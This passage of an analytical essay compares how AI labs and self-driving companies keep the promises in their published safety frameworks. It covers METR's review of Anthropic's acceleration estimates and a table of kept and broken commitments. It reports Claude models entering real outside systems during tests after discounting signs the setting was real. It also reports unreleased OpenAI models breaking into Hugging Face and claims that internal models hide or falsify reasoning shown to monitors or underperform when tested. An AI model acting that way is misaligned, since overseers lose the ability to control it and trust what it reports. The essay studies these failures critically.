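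Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and extends it. Developing new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about ninefold in this example. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, settles on roughly tenfold because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The calculation uses a very simple model of research, so it shows only that the staff's figure is possible.

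Outsiders can check little of this. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information and METR to say where a redaction mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and faster competitors would add to the danger the policy describes. But the details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, and readers can't tell which concern led to each redaction.

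Even so, METR's access was much better than an outsider usually gets. An earlier review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it made no redactions.

### Two versions of the August report

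Anthropic announced in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version of Anthropic's risk report, which METR also read, was less reassuring. Brinsa quotes its statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

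METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading because it left out how close that estimate was to two. Two is also the key number in the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, so readers especially needed to know about the uncertainty.

This did not change METR's view of the immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

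In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey that Anthropic had cited. The evidence was no easier to interpret in August, because the best tests of research ability had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

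Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. This defense addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about wording, because Anthropic could have published its doubt about the factor of two without revealing how it trains its models.

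### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

Under version 3.4, a model can reach the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. As of July, Anthropic's models could not do this. Mowshowitz cites an Anthropic test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, on which its best internal model scored 62.8 per cent.

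The second way is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate. The doubling has to hold against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to bring still faster progress.

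The word "expect" makes the rule more cautious, because a company that waits to observe a doubling may have little time left to prepare. It also makes the rule harder to check, because outsiders might eventually work out how fast models improved but can't see what managers expected on a particular date.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August it put the acceleration below a factor of two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had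 observed from current ones.

Cotra had argued four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate supports that view but doesn't settle it. METR compared recent progress with the average over 19 months, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a period before late 2025. If 1.4 is the right figure, Anthropic had not observed a doubling, so it was defensible for the company to rely on expectation. Doing so also meant that Anthropic didn't have to say whether its models had crossed the threshold by the time of the August report.

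Much less changed in practice than the word "threshold" suggests, and the policy did not require Anthropic to slow down on 10 November. It calls for ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, stronger attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards, and risk reports with at least one independent review. These measures are useful, but Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and METR had just completed a review. The policy also recommends security strong enough to resist well-resourced states, but only as a standard for the whole industry.

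Under the policy in force until February, meeting such a threshold could have had much greater consequences. Since March 2025, that policy had included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with required safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate protection. The company dropped that promise, which would have made the threshold binding, less than nine months before announcing that it had met a threshold of this kind. The old and new definitions differ, so we can't say that the old rule would have forced a pause.

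### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a September assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

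The company deserves credit for calling this misaligned behaviour when it could have blamed only the configuration error. Its monitoring was weaker. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only in a large retrospective review, begun after the events at OpenAI. He uses this to challenge Anthropic's claim in the August risk report that it would probably catch a model doing serious harm. His objection is strong, because the company had missed conspicuous behaviour in its own tests. The tests of the filters and of the internet connection failed in a similar way, because both times staff assumed that a safeguard was working.

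It is hard to say whether Anthropic disclosed the incidents on time. Its policy has sections on roadmaps, risk reports and governance, but none on how soon to tell owners that a model has entered their systems. The public record doesn't show when Anthropic first learned of each case, so outsiders can't tell slow detection from slow disclosure. The first account was also incomplete. Mowshowitz's review of the August report mentions three break-ins, and Anthropic had disclosed a fourth by 9 September, perhaps because it was still searching for cases.

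The risk reports are too slow to fill this gap. The policy promises information on the models' safety "at the time of publication", but the August report covered events only up to 15 July, 30 days earlier. That is a long delay for a report about how fast the models are improving. It probably complied with the policy, though, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists coverage dates among the rules the company had recently changed.

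Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, still ended up with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic because it had voluntarily disclosed alarming facts.

California can do little to enforce the policy's promises. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the policy doesn't automatically expose the company to a fine.

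## What predicted conduct, and how to read an AI safety framework

Like Anthropic, most of the self-driving companies made their promises voluntarily, and some still kept them. Comparing the findings for all 11 companies may show which features of a safety document were associated with a company doing what the document said.

### The findings side by side

"Open" covers promises that outsiders can't check, as well as those with a partial or disputed result. GM's promises covered Cruise's cars.

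| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | What the record showed | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018: finish safety reviews before testing again | Yes | Kept | NTSB |
| Uber, November 2018: two people in every test car | Yes | Kept during the NTSB's investigation | NTSB |
| Uber, November 2018: independent automatic braking | Yes | Kept | NTSB |
| Uber, November 2018: cameras that detect distraction | Their presence, not their effect | Kept | NTSB |
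| GM, 2018: data logger survives a crash | After a crash | Kept in October 2023 | Exponent, working for Cruise |
| GM, 2018: emergency crews can reach remote staff | After a crash | Kept in October 2023 | Emergency crews |
| Starsky, December 2018: selected routes and remote drivers | Yes | Kept on one 9.4-mile run | Trade press |
| TuSimple, about 2020: two people in every test truck | After a crash | Kept on the day of the 2022 crash | TuSimple |
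| Google, July 2023: report on significant new models | Yes | Kept, three weeks after release | Anyone |
| OpenAI, April 2025: publish test results for major launches | Yes | Kept for GPT-6 Astra | Anyone |
| Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.5: sabotage reports on more capable models | Yes | Kept for Claude Opus 4.6 | Anyone |
| GM, 2018: car enters a safe state after a crash | After a crash | Broken in October 2023, though the wording allows exceptions | Cruise's contractors and staff |
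| Waymo, 2020: tests show how a change affects the system | After a failure | Broken by the August 2025 release | Waymo and a school district |
| TuSimple, about 2020: software validates all data and timestamps | Only through a leak | Broken in April 2022 | Press |
| xAI, February 2025: revised framework within three months | Yes | Broken | Anyone |
| OpenAI, April 2025: update the framework before a model reaches Critical | Yes | Broken, though OpenAI wrote "expect" | Anyone |
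| OpenAI, May 2026: continuous monitoring | No | Broken | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, May 2025: no deployment without adequate safeguards | No | Broken on contractor platforms for 11 months | Anthropic |
| GM, 2018: no driverless cars below its performance thresholds | No | Open: thresholds unpublished | Nobody |
| GM, 2018: follow state and local reporting rules | Partly | Open, though Cruise admitted a false federal report | Prosecutors |
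| Waymo, 2017: stay within the operational design domain | No | Open | Nobody |
| Waymo, December 2025: corrected software stays stopped for school buses | Not yet | Open | NHTSA is investigating |
| Tesla, September 2026: Cybercab meets all applicable standards | No | Open | NHTSA is auditing |
| Starsky, December 2018: unmanned trucks at least as safe as others | No | Open: Starsky closed first | Nobody |
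| TuSimple, December 2021: a set distance without unplanned disengagements | No | Open | Nobody |
| Aurora, December 2022: no launch without a strong safety argument | The process, not the argument | Open: evidence private | Nobody |
| OpenAI, April 2025: halt work on Critical models until it specifies safeguards | Partly | Open: OpenAI stopped some work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, April 2025: any employee can raise concerns | No | Open: both sides disagree | Nobody |
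| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards fall short | Yes | Open: withdrawn in February 2026 | Anyone |

The table has 11 kept promises, seven broken ones and 11 open ones, but these counts are not a success rate.

Most of the kept promises concern something a visitor could see or anyone could download, such as a second person in the car or a published report. Four of the seven broken ones concern a process that had to work every time: Waymo's testing, TuSimple's data checks, OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's filters. Unlike a camera, which a company can install once, a filter has to be kept running, and nobody may notice when it stops.

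Four self-driving companies each published a condition for taking the human driver out of the vehicle. The closest equivalents at the AI labs are OpenAI's rule on halting development and Anthropic's promise to pause. Any of these six promises could have stopped a launch or a project. All six remain unresolved, and outsiders can't confirm that a company fully kept any of them.

As far as the public record shows, no regulator was first to discover any of the seven broken promises. Company staff, a leaked document, cameras on school buses and people who compared dates revealed them. Fortune (2025) needed no inside access to report that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

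### Which features went with better conduct

A report's length and technical detail predicted little about the company's conduct. TuSimple's report described a safety committee, a software interlock and several authentication steps, and four months later one of the company's trucks executed an out-of-date steering command. GM's report covered all 12 of NHTSA's safety elements. Detail about one activity may be a sign that a company takes it seriously. Uber's 2018 report was most detailed on its safety drivers, and Uber kept its promises about them, though it also knew that federal investigators were checking.

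A named release condition is more useful, because it sometimes slowed a company down. Aurora postponed its launch while it finished its safety case, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of a rule it had written 16 months earlier. But companies tended to write or change their conditions shortly before they had to meet them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to apply it, TuSimple finished its framework 13 days before its driverless run, and OpenAI released a Critical model while still rewriting its rules for such models. A condition is therefore better evidence if the company set it long before having to meet it and didn't change it afterward.

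Published rates were reliable when the company also gave the mileage and a fair comparison. Outside researchers got a figure for injury crashes close to Waymo's, whereas most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared once Goodall adjusted for road type. Even a sound rate can fail to reveal a dangerous fault, as Waymo's did with school buses.

Access to raw data did more to correct companies' claims than to improve their conduct. The NTSB confirmed Uber's changes, and METR found that Anthropic's public wording had hidden how close its estimate was to a key threshold. Companies that expect good results are more willing to share their data, which makes openness look more effective than it is. Waymo was the most open with crash data, but it went to court to keep parts of its permit application private.

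Cruise filed a false report despite the penalties for doing so, but those penalties gave prosecutors the means to obtain an admission. The deterrent effect on other companies cannot be measured here, because an accurate report does not show why the company told the truth.

A company's response to its previous failure was probably the best predictor of its later conduct, provided we look at what it spent or gave up. After its fatal crash, Uber paid for a second person in every car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. TuSimple added software checks after its crash but kept blaming the crew. This predictor can also fail. Cruise had explained an earlier crash to NHTSA in detail, but it left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its 2023 report.

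With only 11 companies and six features to test, at least one feature could easily have matched the companies' conduct by luck. Hindsight also makes the important sentences look obvious. In 2021 a reader of TuSimple's self-assessment had no particular reason to pick out the line about timestamps. Records on Starsky and Aurora are thin, partly because neither had a serious crash. The predictors can help a reader decide what to ask a company, but the evidence is too weak to forecast its conduct from them.

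### What companies described and what they left out

Companies usually listed their sensors and backup systems, drew diagrams of how they developed and tested software, and said that safety came first.

The companies' safety documents usually left out the facts that mattered most in the investigations. GM did not publish its thresholds. The public learned only from the crash investigation that Uber's software could not anticipate jaywalkers. Outsiders still don't know how often Waymo's remote staff answer a question wrongly. Anthropic could not have told readers that its filters were off on contractor platforms, because it didn't know.

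Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A list of known weaknesses would help attackers and plaintiffs, and staffing can change every month. But a company can publish the number of people who supervise its vehicles or models without helping an attacker much.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialise in software for critical systems such as flight controls, give a deeper reason for the gaps. They argue that complex systems fail when engineers draw the boundary around the equipment or the algorithm and leave out the people and organisations that make it work. They also write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The requirements were wrong or incomplete, as in the Boeing 737 crashes in which designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

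Cruise's crash fits that pattern, because the car pulled over as Cruise had designed it to. A company can therefore report honestly how thoroughly it tests its software against the requirements without revealing that a requirement is dangerous.

### Why mandatory reports matter

When a company leaves something out, outsiders depend on reports that it has to file or on stories that journalists choose to write. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares monthly counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars in the state.

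The media counts and the mandatory reports were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), with the media counts explaining about 1.5 per cent of the month-to-month variation in the mandatory reports. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and her colleagues also sorted each month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion", once from each record. The two results matched in 15.3 per cent of months, against the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. More than half of the months had no incident in the media database, while California received as many as 22 collision reports in a single month. The mandatory record changed level in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, and the media record showed none of these shifts.

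The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers count 85 overlapping months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The media database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of human-supervised Teslas, while many of the state's reports concern scrapes that no journalist would cover. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the press misses serious crashes. The mandatory record is also incomplete, since Cruise believed that the state's written-report rule did not cover its deployed cars. Still, media counts were almost useless for judging whether crashes were becoming more frequent.

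California also collects mileage, which allowed Abraham and colleagues to calculate media-reported incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate appeared to fall, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274).

The public record on AI labs is more like the media database than California's collision reports. It consists mainly of what labs choose to disclose and what journalists discover, because SB 53 requires labs to report only events far more serious than those collisions and keeps individual reports from the public.

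### What independent tests can find

An independent test can reveal a dangerous behaviour before it leads to a reportable crash. Liu and colleagues tried out their proposed testing programme at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, and published the results in October 2026. They mainly tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving.

The first test covered 14 basic skills in simulation. For each skill, the researchers created 33 to 99 situations of varying difficulty and ran each one three times. The software failed a skill if it collided even once. Autoware passed six of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it collided in 79 per cent of runs in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. It also failed the unprotected left turn, although it crashed in only 2.6 per cent of those runs.

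For the second test, the software drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity in traffic. The researchers estimated one crash about every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found faults they had not been looking for. In one roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid another car and then got stuck, an error its developers have since fixed. At an intersection, it stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one.

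These results don't describe commercial robotaxis, and Liu and his colleagues accept that Autoware may not perform as well as Waymo's system. They also tested a Tesla using Full Self-Driving on a real track, with a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, which is encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

Such tests would have missed some of the failures in the table of promises. A track test with a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might well have exposed the fault in Uber's software. The simulation probably would not have, because the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every object, whereas Uber's system kept misclassifying what its sensors detected. Most of the skill tests end as soon as a collision occurs, so they would have missed what Cruise's car did after its collision. They would have caught Waymo's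 school-bus problem only if someone had thought to add a school bus, since the only traffic rule they tested was stopping at a red light.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI labs have no standard unit of exposure like the mile. They could count conversations, hours of work by agents or training runs, and each would give a different rate. When Abraham and her colleagues studied deepfakes, they had to estimate exposure from the number of stars users had given eight projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars measure how popular the projects are, not how many deepfakes people make.

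Harm is equally hard to count, because an agent may enter a system it should have stayed out of without causing visible damage. OpenAI published 19 cases of misbehaviour, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a lot for the amount of work its agents did. Anthropic did count the exchanges on its contractor platforms, but it used one of its own models to classify which transcripts were high risk.

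A car crash also tends to have witnesses. Austin's school district could check Waymo's account against its own cameras, and emergency crews were at the scene of Cruise's crash. But if a model misbehaves inside a lab's network, the lab's logs may be the only evidence. The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters had also turned off the logging.

Models can also cause harm before release. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, so a framework that controls only public release would have applied too late. That gap may become more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others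 want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could delay releases. Mills's sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues, so we can't infer from the report what share of staff agree with them. The report also doesn't establish that either company broke a promise. But the sources' account of hard-to-contain models is consistent with the break-ins both companies have disclosed, and is a good reason to read a framework's rules on internal use before its rules on release.

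Testing is harder too. AI testers worry that a model may behave more carefully because it has recognised a test, which the researchers at Mcity had no reason to worry about with Autoware. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

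### What safety engineers think of AI safety cases

Several labs now plan to use safety cases, partly because test scores alone don't show that a model is safe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case, unlike a framework, covers one model in one setting. It also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough. As an illustration, the paper defines unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

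Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that in most AI safety cases, the argument for releasing a model is that testers found nothing dangerous. In aviation, they point out, the argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing only one part of it. They want developers to build the case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

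Bloomfield and Rushby are blunter, writing that methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, give "very low confidence" because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. They recommend monitoring the model's behaviour with a separate, simpler component that engineers can check thoroughly. They also want authors to record every serious doubt about the argument and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. That would help outside readers more than another list of tests, because it would show them where the company thinks its case is weakest.

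Safety cases, the engineers' own method, have less evidence behind them than their long history suggests. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) favours them but acknowledges critics' point that there is little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. It also cites the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan, which showed how a safety case can turn into paperwork. Arguing that a model is safe because it is well designed is also hard when its designers can't explain how it reaches its answers. When a lab promises a safety case, readers should ask who outside the company will see it and whether it includes the lab's doubts.

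### A reading procedure, applied to Google's framework

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google promises that if a model reaches one of its thresholds for misuse, the company will release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Readers can judge how much that promise is worth in six steps.

1. **Note the version and compare it with earlier ones.** This is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, and Google DeepMind lists three earlier versions. In February 2025 Google required approval only before "general availability". The rule now covers external deployments, which Google defines as releases to anyone outside the company. That is a real improvement, because Google could no longer avoid the review by calling a public release experimental, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

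2. **Find what triggers the promise.** The review is compulsory only if Google concludes that the model has reached a critical capability level, or a lower "tracked" level that it has set for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google treats a model below these levels as an acceptable risk, so the promise is only as good as the tests that come before it.

3. **Read the definitions and footnotes for exceptions.** Google may skip its capability assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. For misuse, it requires no such approval for internal use. It is stricter about models that could accelerate AI research or escape human control, where the review also covers high-risk internal uses.

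4. **Look for a name and a number.** Google doesn't say which body makes the decision or how much risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Substack, calls the new governance section "thin". Google may also take rivals into account. If another company's public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google can treat its own release as adding less risk. OpenAI promised to announce publicly if it relaxed its safeguards for a similar reason, but Google makes no such promise.

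5. **Identify the record that would show a breach, and who holds it.** The best evidence would be a dated decision by the governance function, which only Google has. Google aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk, and "may also consider" telling other organisations. It does not commit to publishing the decision.

6. **Try the promise on a real release.** Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders first, as Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported on 30 September. Google's safety post, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, followed on 13 October. The defenders were outside Google, so if Argon had reached a misuse threshold, the governance function should have approved that first release before it took place. The date of the post can't settle this,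 because Google may have made the decision weeks before writing about it. Without a dated decision, the finding is "not checkable".

Google could make this promise testable by naming the body responsible and publishing the date of its decision with each model's safety report. Neither disclosure would reveal how to misuse the model.
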